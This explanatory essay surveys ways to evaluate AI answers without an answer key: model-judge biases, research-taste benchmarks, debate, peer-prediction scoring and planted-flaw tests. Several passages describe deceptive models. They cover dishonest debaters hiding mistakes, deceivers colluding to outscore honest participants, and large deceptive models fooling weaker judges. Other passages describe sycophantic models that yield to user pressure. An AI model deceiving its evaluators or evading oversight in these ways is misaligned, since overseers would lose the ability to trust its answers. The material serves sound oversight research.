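*Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness* (Herrera-Berg, Vergara Browne and colleagues, 2023) tested models on pseudo-profound sentences, which sound deep but mean little, such as "Consciousness is the growth of coherence, and of us." As with Barnum statements, readers have to supply the meaning themselves. In an older study, 198 people had rated such sentences from 1 (not at all profound) to 5 (very profound), giving an average of 2.56, below the middle of the scale. The models' reported average was 3.70.

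The models' ratings still correlated with people's across statements, so a check based only on ranking would have passed models that rated empty sentences far too highly. Asking the models to reason step by step made no significant difference. Showing GPT-4 a few examples brought its ratings down to the human level, but this requires someone to first identify which sentences are empty. One model, Tk-Instruct, gave low ratings to everything, including motivational sentences that people found profound, so its low ratings for nonsense weren't evidence that it could recognize nonsense.

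The version of Llama 2 trained with RLHF rated every statement higher than the version without it. This would be expected if learning from human approval makes a model more credulous, but the comparison covers only two models. All the models in the experiment are long out of date, so its figures can't be applied to current judges.

### Order and length

A model judge may favor whichever answer comes first, so De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues presented each pair of arguments in both orders. The smaller judge's choice changed with the order on 29.9% of pairs, and it rated another 3.6% as ties. The larger judge left only 10.7% undecided. On the pairs they decided, the two judges agreed with the crowd almost equally often, 78.5% of the time for the smaller and 80.4% for the larger.

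Those two figures leave out the pairs each judge skipped, which makes the judges look more alike than they are. If a coin toss settled those pairs, the smaller judge would agree with the crowd on about 69% of all pairs and the larger one on about 77%. A judge's accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how many pairs it skipped.

Evaluators usually deal with order effects by judging each pair in both orders and either averaging the results or counting contradictory verdicts as a tie. This stops the order from deciding the winner, but it doesn't make the judge better at telling the two answers apart.

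Length bias is harder to remove, at least when the judge's verdicts are used as a training reward. When De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues had the smaller Gemma model judge its own answers during training, it favored the longer ones. They penalized any answer that was longer than the others written for the same question, which canceled the preference almost exactly. The answers still grew from 780 words to 1,078 on average, because the penalty depended only on relative length and had no effect when all the answers got longer together.

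### Do judges prefer their own answers?

Many studies, including *Beyond the Surface*, have reported that model judges favor their own writing. If so, a company that uses its own model as the judge will overrate its own products. But self-preference is hard to measure, because a model that picks its own answer may have written the better one.

To test whether a model judge favors its own answers, researchers have looked only at cases where an independent standard favors the rival's answer. A judge that still votes for itself looks biased. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that these tend to be cases the judge finds difficult. A model that couldn't solve a problem may also be unable to tell which solution is right, and will then guess, voting for its own wrong answer about half the time.

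They correct for this by replacing the judge's own poor answer with a poor answer from a different model, while keeping the request and the rival answer the same. If the judge gives its own answer a 40% chance of being better and the other model's answer a 38% chance, its self-preference is 2 percentage points rather than 40.

They reran four earlier studies with this correction, covering nine datasets and 16 models, and about half of the results stopped being statistically significant. Their introduction attributes 89.6% of measured self-preference, on average, to the judges' uncertainty. The abstract words that figure differently, so the individual results are a safer guide. These are the results for six sizes of the open model Qwen 2.5 on requests from AlpacaEval:

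| Size of the judge, in billions of parameters | Average vote for its own worse answer | Excess over the vote for another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5 | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| 3 | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7 | 37.6% | +4.9 points |
| 14 | 24.9% | +9.2 points |
| 32 | 22.3% | +11.9 points |

On the uncorrected measure, the smallest models look the most biased. After the correction, they show no self-preference and were apparently guessing, while the largest model shows the most. The evidence covers only one family of old models on one dataset, but it is a reason not to read the paper as dismissing self-preference, which may be a small problem in weak judges and a larger one in the capable judges that people use.

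The correction works best when there is an answer key. AlpacaEval has none, so Roytburg and colleagues called an answer worse when at least two of three other language models preferred its rival. Suppose a judge prefers brief answers more strongly than those three models do. It will write brief answers and vote for them, but it won't favor another model's worse answers in the same way. The test will count this as self-preference, although the judge is applying a consistent standard that may be as good as the majority's. When a question has no correct answer, votes alone can't distinguish favoritism from a difference in taste.

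### TASTE and the judgment of research proposals

Research proposals are hard to judge because it may take years to learn whether a project was worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked whether models can at least predict which proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores.

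At first the scores were close to useless as a standard. When one researcher preferred one proposal to another, researchers from the other pair agreed 53% of the time. Discussion alone didn't help, since agreement across all judgments was 49% afterwards. Agreement reached 68% only for judgments made after discussion in which the researcher reported strong confidence. Baig and colleagues kept these judgments, required a gap of at least two points between the scores, and limited how often any one proposal could appear. That left 92 pairs from 50 proposals. They estimate that other researchers would agree with 77% of the labels.

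The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time when it had the most time to reason and 48% when it had the least. The lowest score among the other models was 41%. Someone guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so only Fable 5's 60% was above chance, and only narrowly.

Swapping the order of the two proposals also changed some models' probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models improved by 17 points on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 matched the labels on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If its overall score was 60%, it matched only about a quarter of the other 18. A score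 that far below chance suggests a consistent preference that the researchers didn't share, rather than ignorance.

Newer models didn't always score better. Several released after Fable 5, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, did no better than chance, though with 92 pairs a real improvement of several points could easily go undetected.

Readers on the forum LessWrong objected that the comparison was unfair because the researchers, unlike the models, had discussed the proposals. One reader calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. Baig and colleagues replied that giving a model more time to reason is a better equivalent than staging a discussion, but accepted that it might be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals.

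### What the expert labels stand for

A model can fail to match the labels because it judges badly or because it judges differently. Which is more likely depends on why the researchers disagreed. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had a language model sort the disagreements by cause. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Discussion can correct both kinds of mistake. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would work in new situations. These questions have right answers, but nobody will know them until the experiments are done. A further 21% came from weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently, where there may be no right answer.

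Discussion and filtering probably remove many of the misreadings. They also remove pairs on which informed people have lasting disagreements, and those may include the most original proposals. Confident researchers from two overlapping professional circles tend to agree on the remaining pairs, so the labels are a reasonable standard for a model meant to save those researchers time. A model that picked the proposals most likely to succeed might still score badly against them, because no one has carried out the 50 projects to see which succeed.

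A test based on results leads to a very different conclusion. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for every model. Taste was measured by how little compute a researcher needed, so matching an expert's score with half the experimental compute counted as having twice the expert's taste. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had 2.3 times the taste of the best human attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

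The two tests are compatible because TasteVal gives the model its problem, whereas judging a proposal includes deciding whether the problem is worth solving. The researchers who provided the TASTE labels may well see something about a problem's worth that models miss. But a model can predict experts' preferences poorly and still outperform experts on questions that an experiment can settle. If TASTE had been the only test, its scores would have looked like a general measure of models' research judgment.

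### Two models argue before a judge

One LessWrong reader wondered whether models would do better on TASTE if they could debate the proposals. Irving, Christiano and Amodei had already proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to help a judge who can't check an answer alone. Two models receive the same question and defend different answers. They take turns making short statements and can attack what the other has said. A human judge then decides which model was more truthful and helpful. Training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser.

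The proposal depends on the claim that it's harder to lie than to refute a lie. A false conclusion needs at least one false step, and the opponent only has to find one. Suppose an argument has 1,024 steps, and one is wrong. A judge listening to a single adviser might have to check them all. In a debate, the opponent can point to the half that contains the mistake, then keep narrowing it down by half, and after ten rounds the judge has one step left to check.

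Debate works only if the opponent can find the mistake in a flawed argument and the judge can recognize it. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano described how a dishonest debater could build a long argument containing a mistake that neither side can locate. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed a version in which an honest debater can win without much more computing power than the dishonest one. Their proof assumes that the conclusion isn't too sensitive to small changes in the probabilities of individual claims.

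Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one adviser argues for a single answer and the judge decides whether to accept it. In experiments, the adviser has to defend the wrong answer half the time. The Bradley-Terry formula can illustrate the advantage of debate. Suppose an adviser's skill adds 2 to how convincing it is, defending the right answer adds 0.5, and defending the wrong one subtracts 0.5. The judge accepts the right answer 1/(1 + exp(−2.5)), or 92%, of the time, but also accepts the wrong one 82% of the time, so its overall accuracy is only 55%. If two equally skilled debaters face each other, their skill cancels out. The one defending the right answer has an advantage of 1, and the judge is right 73% of the time.

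The same calculation shows how debate fails. If the debater defending the wrong answer is more skilled by 1, the judge's accuracy falls back to 50%. If neither answer is true or false, neither debater has the advantage of defending the truth, and the more skilled debater wins.

### Debate experiments with a hidden answer

Most debate experiments use difficult questions about a text that the debaters can read and the judge can't. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used people as both debaters and judges. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing a single adviser.

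Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) replaced the debaters with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Human judges answered 88% of questions correctly after a debate, compared with 60% when they had neither the text nor any arguments. Model judges answered 76% correctly after a debate and 48% without the text or arguments. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate, whereas accuracy fell when Wen and colleagues trained a single model to argue for its answer.

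Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on more kinds of question, including mathematics and coding, with weaker models judging stronger ones. On every kind of task, judges were more accurate with debate than with a single adviser arguing for a randomly assigned answer. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped only on the reading questions, where the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, and the results on other tasks were mixed.

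In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Some of these judges started out skeptical of the scientific consensus. Debate made judges 4 to 10 percentage points more accurate than a single AI adviser did, and some skeptical judges moved towards the accurate view. This matters for sycophancy because, in a debate, a second chatbot has to argue against one that agrees with the user.

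To measure accuracy, the researchers in all these experiments used questions with an answer key, which they kept from the judge. Using debate for questions that have no answer key is therefore an extrapolation, and the reading experiments are an especially favorable starting point. Khan and colleagues' debaters could quote the text, and the judge could see which quotations were genuine, so a debater could counter a lie about the passage with evidence that the judge could trust.

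Parts of the pharmacist's question resemble this. If one debater says her hospital can't enforce the clause in her contract, the other can quote the clause and the relevant law. But if one argues that she owes her children a secure income and the other that they need a parent who likes her work, neither has to lie. The debate may still help her by raising considerations she had overlooked, but it gives her no reason to think the winner is right. An evaluator who counted wins would again be collecting preference judgments, this time between speeches.

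### Rewarding good moral arguments

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues used questions of this kind to test a related hope, that a model rewarded for arguing well will also learn to judge well. They took 156 moral dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels and used a logic program to confirm that, as they had encoded the dilemmas, no action could satisfy both conflicting duties in any of them. This ruled out easy compromises but didn't establish which duty mattered more.

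The smaller Gemma model wrote eight arguments about each dilemma from a given ethical viewpoint, such as utilitarianism. It then compared all 28 possible pairs in both orders and picked the better argument each time. Training rewarded the winning arguments. This was a tournament rather than a debate, because no argument was written in reply to another and the model judged its own arguments.

Training made the model's writing more commanding. "Must" and "should" became much more common, while "because" and "though" became rarer. The researchers then gave the model tests it hadn't trained on:

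| What the test measured | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Changed its verdict on an ambiguous dilemma when the options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Gave indirect replies to people asking for advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sided with whoever was telling the story, from both sides of a conflict | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepted the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picked the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

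The model became more consistent and more direct, and people who ask for advice might well have liked it better. But it was just as likely as before to side with the person telling the story, a little more likely to accept that person's assumptions, and slightly worse at the fables, the only one of these tests with correct answers. The researchers suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict starts from whatever the user has said because that is easiest. If the pharmacist writes that the clause is unenforceable, such a model might assume she's right and tell her firmly what she must do.

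Consistency was easy to get in other ways. When given four arbitrary examples of answered dilemmas, the untrained model changed its verdict only 4.3% of the time, and with four carefully chosen ones, 2.1%. The chosen examples also made it side with the storyteller less often (26.8% of the time), but led it to accept the user's framing in 29% of cases. An evaluator who used consistency as a substitute for an answer key would have rated these two versions best without noticing how often the second accepted the user's framing.

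The experiment used one small model and ran each version of the training once. The models scored some of the measures themselves, including acceptance of the user's framing, though the larger Gemma judge also found an increase. No person rated the trained model's arguments. The researchers didn't try an independent judge during training, so they can't say whether the commanding style came from the model judging itself or from rewarding good arguments in general.

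The results therefore suggest that arguing well is no substitute for judging well, but they don't show whether an opponent would have helped by attacking the assumptions that the trained model accepted. Researchers could test this by making two models argue over the same dilemmas, rewarding each for exposing the other's unsupported premises, and then repeating the tests on framing and on siding with the storyteller.

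## Scoring answers by how well they predict other answers

Peer prediction scores an answer by how much it helps to predict other people's or models' answers, so it needs neither an answer key nor a judge. Economists developed it for reports that nobody can verify. Debate and model-judge evaluations still require a judge to decide which answer is better, and that decision can reward whatever the judge happens to like.

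Paying people just for agreeing wouldn't work, because a reviewer with an unusual opinion would earn more by writing what she expects everyone else to write. The scoring rule has to pay her more for an honest answer, even when she expects others to disagree.

### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed a rule of this kind, the Bayesian truth serum. Each respondent answers a question and also predicts what share of the group will give each answer. Answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted score well. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, write the score as the sum of two parts:

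information score = log(actual share giving your answer / predicted share)

prediction score = sum over all answers of actual share × log(your predicted share / actual share)

The logarithms are natural, and the predicted share in the first line is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. The prediction score is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise.

Suppose an evaluator asks a large group of raters whether they ever vote without reading both answers. "Yes" is embarrassing and nobody can check. In fact 40% do it. Those raters think the habit is common and predict that 40% will say yes, while the others predict 20%. If everyone is honest, the geometric mean of the predictions is 26.4% for "yes" and 71.3% for "no". The information scores are

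yes: log(0.40 / 0.264) ≈ 0.42

no: log(0.60 / 0.713) ≈ −0.17

The raters who said yes also predicted perfectly, so they lose nothing on the second part. The others lose another 0.10.

When the raters answered, they didn't know what share would say yes, so they couldn't know that "yes" would score higher. A rater who always reads both answers expects 20% to say yes. If she were right, and the two groups made the same predictions as before, "yes" would earn −0.14 and "no" would earn 0.06. She therefore expects to score higher by telling the truth, and so does a rater who skips. People treat their own habits as evidence of what others do, so each person expects the others to underestimate how common that person's answer is.

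Prelec proved that honesty is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, meaning nobody expects to gain by lying if everyone else is honest. The result holds only for a very large group whose members start from the same background beliefs.

### From survey answers to written ones

Reviews and advice don't fit this format, because hardly any two people write the same text and nobody can state a probability for every possible review. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed a different rule in 2005 that scores a report by how well it predicts one other person's report. But whoever runs the scheme has to know in advance how people's reports are related.

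Language models can supply a rough version of that knowledge because they assign a probability to any text that might follow a given text. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, used one to score written reviews. Their paper opens with an example of the kind of review they wanted to stop rewarding, in which the reviewer complains that a paper's methods "do not seem very rigorous" without naming any fault.

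Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply the idea to answers written by AI models. The answer they are scoring is called the source, and another participant's answer to the same question is the target. A separate language model, called the expert, estimates how probable the target is, first without the source and then with it. The source earns

log P(target given source) − log P(target)

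The expert reads three earlier questions with answers from two students, Alice and Bob, then a new question with Alice's answer. The researchers record the probability the expert assigns to each word of Bob's actual answer. They repeat this without Alice's answers and take the difference, never asking the expert which answer is better. Every participant is paired with every other in both roles, and its score is its average difference in Alice's role.

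### Reviews of one proposal

Suppose several people review the same research proposal. The first writes that the evaluation could be stronger. Reviewers write this so often that the expert already gave a probability of 0.8 to finding it in the next review, and after reading the first review it still gives 0.8. The remark earns

log(0.8 / 0.8) = 0

The second reviewer points out that both groups in the planned experiment would get the same prompts, so comparing them can't show anything. The expert had given 0.05 to another reviewer raising this, and now gives 0.40. If the other reviewer does raise it, the remark earns

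log(0.40 / 0.05) = log 8 ≈ 2.1

If the other reviewer doesn't, the remark costs something, because the expert has lowered its probability of silence from 0.95 to 0.60, and log(0.60 / 0.95) is about −0.46. For a real flaw that other reviewers notice 40% of the time, the average is about +0.56. For an invented one that they mention only 5% of the time, it's about −0.33. A reviewer therefore can't profit from being specific unless other people can find the same thing. (The real calculation covers the whole text of a review, including its style, and doesn't pick out single remarks.)

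Barnum statements earn almost nothing under this rule, however many people would accept them. By the rules of probability,

P(target given source) / P(target) = P(source given target) / P(source)

If reviewers make a remark about nearly every proposal, it's about as likely to appear beside this target as beside any other. The right-hand side is then about 1, and its logarithm is about 0. The vague statement has a similar ratio because 95% of its intended readers and 93% of other people accept it, which gives a logarithm of 0.02. The specific statement, which 60% of its intended readers and 10% of other people accept, has a logarithm of 1.8.

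But useful advice can also be predictable. If an expert reads the pharmacist's question and estimates a 0.9 probability that a sensible reply will mention the startup's funding, mentioning it can add at most log(1 / 0.9), or about 0.11, to a reply's score.

### What the theorems assume

Qiu and colleagues prove two results. The first is that honest answering is an equilibrium when all participants and experts share the same beliefs about how answers are related, and that no other equilibrium then gives any participant a higher expected score. The proof uses the data processing inequality, by which altering a message can't add information about anything else. Distorting an answer therefore can't make it a better predictor of the other answers.

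"Honest" here means reporting what one believes, so a participant can be honest and wrong. The theorem also allows other strategies to tie with honesty. If every participant swapped "sound" and "flawed", and the expert had learned to expect this, the answers would predict one another just as well as honest ones.

The second theorem doesn't require shared beliefs. It assumes instead that participants and experts draw their beliefs from a common distribution and that there are limits on how far those beliefs vary. With enough participants and experts, honesty is then very likely to be an approximate equilibrium, in which nobody can expect to gain more than a small amount ε by lying. For a question with four possible answers, with both limits on how far beliefs vary set to 1, ε set to 0.1, and a 5% chance of failure, the theorem's formula requires about 1,500 participants and as many experts.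 Smaller pools may also work, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary. But the experiments mostly used a handful of models, so their results have to be judged without the theorem's guarantee.

### Experiments with hidden answer keys

Qiu and colleagues used 37,079 questions from 85 fields, including mathematics, medicine, law and philosophy. Every question had an answer key or a rule for checking answers. They turned the multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones and used the keys only after scoring, to measure accuracy.

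In the training experiment, the researchers first damaged a model with 8 billion parameters by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then collected new answers from four copies of the original model, one of them instructed to deceive, and scored the answers by peer prediction. The expert used for scoring had only 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth of the damaged model's size. Training the damaged model on 120,000 pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers restored most of its lost accuracy. Training it on the verdicts of an ordinary model judge worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

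A second set of experiments tested whether scores could separate honest answers from deceptive ones by the same model. Ordinary judges did worse than guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the deceptive model was over 100 times the size of the expert, and generally worked better as the size gap grew. According to the paper, a strong expert can work out the target's answer alone, so the source makes little difference to its prediction. A weak expert has to rely on the source, so an honest source improves its prediction a lot and a deceptive one worsens it a lot. The pattern also held for Wen and colleagues' RLHF-trained model, which was not instructed to deceive.

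The paper's appendix is less encouraging. It reports how well the scores of single answers correlated with whether those answers were correct, for participants of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters:

| Size of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Ordinary model judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
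| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the largest expert, wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones, and the largest judge beat every version of peer prediction. All the correlations are low, partly because a single answer is either right or wrong, which limits how closely a continuous score can correlate with correctness. Peer prediction scores had a correlation of 0.50 with accuracy when averaged over whole fields.

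But the correlation varied widely by field, from 0.82 in biology and 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suspect that beliefs differ less in the sciences, so the assumption of shared beliefs would hold better there. Advice and essays probably resemble the humanities more than mathematics, so the strongest results are in fields where a method that works without an answer key is least needed.

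Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing an expert by testing several on tasks that have an answer key. The table shows how much depends on that choice. Career advice has no answer key, so someone evaluating it would have to choose the expert using other kinds of questions and hope that the best expert for those is also the best for advice.

### Experiments on reviews

Academic reviews come closer to having no correct answer. In *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024) scored reviews with the same difference of logarithms, after a language model had rewritten them all in a standard style. In one test, students had reviewed 30 project proposals from a machine learning class, and an instructor had graded their comments. The best version of the score had a correlation of 0.48 with the instructor's grades, compared with 0.54 for GPT-4o used as an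 ordinary judge.

The two methods differed more when the researchers tampered with reviews of 300 conference papers. They replaced some with reviews a model wrote from the abstract alone. GPT-4o rated these 0.72 standard deviations higher than the human reviews they replaced, while the best peer prediction score put them 0.57 lower. Adding the same meaningless sentences to every review raised GPT-4o's ratings slightly but didn't raise the peer prediction scores. GPT-4o was better at detecting missing text, though. Deleting every second sentence of a review lowered its ratings by 1.29 standard deviations, compared with 0.41 for peer prediction.

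Peer prediction resisted the tricks that make a review look thorough, but it was less sensitive to some real losses of content. An evaluator who can use both peer prediction and a judge could look for answers that the judge scores high and peer prediction scores low.

### Cheap signals

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) make the most damaging objection to peer prediction in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*. Students who grade one another's essays can see length, formatting and grammar at a glance. If they all grade by length, their grades predict one another very well, even though no one has judged how good the essays are.

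Suppose half the essays are good and half are long, and length has nothing to do with quality. Two students who read carefully agree 70% of the time. Each scores log(0.7 / 0.5) when they agree and log(0.3 / 0.5) when they don't, for an average of 0.08. If both instead pass the long essays and fail the short ones, they always agree and score log(1 / 0.5), or 0.69. Grading by length scores over eight times as high without requiring them to read the essays.

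This doesn't contradict Qiu and colleagues' first theorem, which compares honest reports with distortions of the same private opinion. A student who grades by length is reporting something other than an opinion about quality, so the theorem doesn't cover her case.

Gao and colleagues prove that no scoring rule can prevent this if it uses only the participants' reports, without advance knowledge of how those reports are related. If such a rule can get people to report either of two kinds of information honestly, one kind earns at least as high a score as the other, and the reports don't show which kind the evaluator wanted. There is therefore always a possible situation in which the irrelevant kind scores at least as well. If it also takes no effort to observe, while careful reading does, everyone is better off ignoring quality.

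Lu and colleagues respond by removing the low-effort signal from the score. They give the expert a synopsis, such as the paper's abstract, before it makes either prediction, so a review that only repeats the abstract adds nothing the expert doesn't already know. Both of their scoring rules gave lower scores to GPT-4's reviews than to human ones, and lower scores still to GPT-3.5's. The version with the synopsis penalized both models more. This doesn't violate the impossibility result, because the expert has outside knowledge of what reviews usually contain and the evaluator decides what counts as low-effort.

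That decision can change the result, though. When Xu and colleagues subtracted only the abstract, several large models scored higher than the average human reviewer. When they also subtracted the strengths and weaknesses that the papers' authors had stated, the human reviewers came first. Xu and colleagues think the models had been repeating the authors' remarks, which people tend to leave out.

The pharmacist's question can itself serve as the synopsis. Qiu and colleagues' expert is always given the question, so a reply gains little by repeating her age, job and number of children. It also gains little by agreeing with an opinion she has stated, if the expert already predicts that chatbots will do so. But models also share habits that nobody has listed, such as recommending a pros-and-cons table or ending with encouragement, and an expert that doesn't predict these habits will count them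 as information.

Instead of a probability, Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, ask a model a simple question about each pair of answers: do they come from the same source, for example two summaries of one document? Their score is

share of real pairs recognized + share of shuffled pairs recognized − 1

This is close to a decoy test, except that a model compares the answers with each other, instead of a person comparing them with her own case. When the researchers disguised bad answers, the score still ranked a pair of faithful answers above a pair containing a bad one 70% to 77% of the time. Model judges rating quality were right 54% to 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But Robertson and Koyejo concede that participants could defeat the score by adding the same unhelpful material to their answers. The data processing inequality protects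 against a participant altering its own answer, but not against two participants adding the same thing.

### When everyone says nothing

Participants can also coordinate on an empty answer. If every reviewer writes "good work, minor revisions needed", a rule that rewards agreement gives them all full marks. The difference of logarithms gives them a score near zero, lower than honest reviews would get, because an expert that has learned the pattern predicts the phrase with near certainty before reading anyone's review.

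A group can still get stuck giving uninformative reports. Gao and colleagues point out that if everyone else's reports are unrelated to what they have seen, no one gains by being the first to report honestly. They cite three experiments in which people reported truthfully and one in which people colluded on uninformative reports.

Similar training or instructions can coordinate models' answers, so the models may not need to collude. Qiu and colleagues ran one experiment with a 7-billion-parameter expert and four participants, some of them instructed to deceive. A single deceiver scored worse than the honest participants, but two or three deceivers scored better. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest participants still outscored two deceivers, and the results against three were mixed. Qiu and colleagues describe guarantees against collusion as an open problem.

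Gao and colleagues propose a solution that uses some trusted evaluations. A teaching assistant grades a few essays chosen at random, the students who graded those essays earn more for agreeing with the assistant, and everyone else gets a fixed reward. Honest effort is then each student's best choice whatever the other students do. Gao and colleagues also prove that replacing the fixed reward with any of the existing peer prediction rules they examined never reduces the number of trusted grades needed and may increase it. This is because peer prediction gives students a reason to give the grades they expect others to give.

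### Shared errors

A shared mistake makes answers predict one another just as a shared insight does. If several chatbots answer honestly but wrongly that the pharmacist's hospital can't enforce her contract, each answer helps to predict the others. Adding more chatbots that make the same mistake would increase the evaluator's confidence without correcting the error, just as adding votes does when raters share a bias.

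Models share mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, but there was no way to tell which one from the vote.

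Choosing models from different companies may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that language-model judges from different providers are about as correlated as judges from the same one. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) is more favorable to combining models, but only to the extent that their errors differ, and it describes a minimum error rate set by their shared blind spots. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that in the extreme case where every reviewer submitted text from GPT-4o, their method's score might unfairly rank GPT-4o first.

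Mytsyk and colleagues found a use for the truth serum that doesn't require independent errors. They asked one model true-or-false questions while a simulated user pressed for a particular answer. For each question they sampled a group of responses, each with an answer and a prediction of how the rest of the group would answer, and used the truth serum's score as the training reward. After training, the model changed its answer under pressure 4% of the time, down from 23%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. They used an answer key to measure accuracy but not to train the model.

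Every respondent in that experiment was the same model, so they shared all its misconceptions. The reward could train the model to answer sincerely, standing by what it already believed, but could not correct its false beliefs. The gain in accuracy depended on the model usually being right when not under pressure.

Mytsyk and colleagues also compared four scoring rules. Only the two that give higher scores to rarer or less expected answers reduced sycophancy. They suggest that the reduction comes from rewarding surprise rather than agreement, but regard this as a conjecture because they tested only four rules on one dataset.

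### The reviewer who is right alone

Suppose only one of four reviewers notices that the proposal's two groups would get the same prompts. Her remark raises the expert's probability that the others will mention it, but none of them does. She loses 0.46 against each colleague, while the reviewer who asked for a stronger evaluation loses nothing, so the most useful of the four reviews may get the lowest score.

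Qiu and colleagues argue that a well-informed source can still score well, because someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where other people will go wrong. If the reviewer adds that the flaw is easy to miss, a good expert won't expect her colleagues to mention it, so she will lose very little, but she still earns nothing for finding the flaw.

The truth serum works better for people who give minority answers. Lu and colleagues recount a well-known example from later work by Prelec and others, in which people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most say yes because it's a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. People who know this also tend to know that others will get it wrong, so they predict many "yes" answers, while those who say yes expect few people to disagree. If the group predicts that 20% will say no and 35% do, "no" is more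 popular than expected. Choosing the surprisingly popular answer then gives the correct result, even though the majority said yes.

This method needs a crowd in which a fair number of people know the answer. On a panel of four, one reviewer is 25% of the group. Say each reviewer names the proposal's main flaw and predicts what the others will name. If the predictions for the real flaw average 5%, the one reviewer who found it gets an information score of log(0.25 / 0.05), or 1.6. But a reviewer who invents a flaw that nobody else would think of, with predictions averaging 1%, gets log(0.25 / 0.01), or 3.2. Someone has to check the proposal to find out which of them is right.

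## Checking an evaluation against planted flaws, hidden answers and later outcomes

An evaluator who can't tell how good a research proposal is can still make it worse on purpose and check whether the raters or the model judge prefer the original. For example, she could change a planned experiment so that both groups get the same prompts. This planted-flaw test is one of three partial ways to learn whether an evaluation resists persuasion when there is no answer key. She can also try the evaluation on questions whose answers she knows and the raters don't, or compare people's current approval with later outcomes.

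### Planting a flaw

To test for persuasion as well as carelessness, the evaluator damages an answer's content and keeps or improves its polish. The fooled rate is then

pairs in which the evaluation prefers the damaged version / all pairs

with a tie counting as half. An evaluation that always notices the damage scores 0%, and one that can't tell the versions apart scores 50%. A higher rate means that polish is beating substance.

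Suppose she collects 200 sound replies to people with job offers. She deletes the most important warning from each, such as the pharmacist's sentence about months of funding, and rewrites the rest in a warmer and more confident style. Raters prefer the damaged version in 130 of the 200 pairs, so the fooled rate is 65%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 58% to 72%. When she repeats the test without the rewriting, the rate is 30%, so raters evidently notice that the warning is missing when nothing else has changed. In Bradley-Terry terms, deleting the warning lowers a reply's score by 0.85, and the new style raises it by 1.47, about 1.7 times as much.

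Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, ran a similar test on 600 research ideas. They had a language model remove the substance from the ideas or break their logic, then present them with grand or overconfident claims. Four general-purpose model judges scored the plain, sound version higher only 55.4% of the time. Ties count as failures, so the fooled rate is at most 45%. Asking the judges to consider the influence of style raised the share of sound versions scored higher to only 57.1%, while a separate model trained to label the style for the judge raised it to 89.9%. In one setting, a specialized reviewing model gave nearly every idea the same score, which made it seem almost immune to style. An evaluator should therefore report ties as well as the fooled rate.

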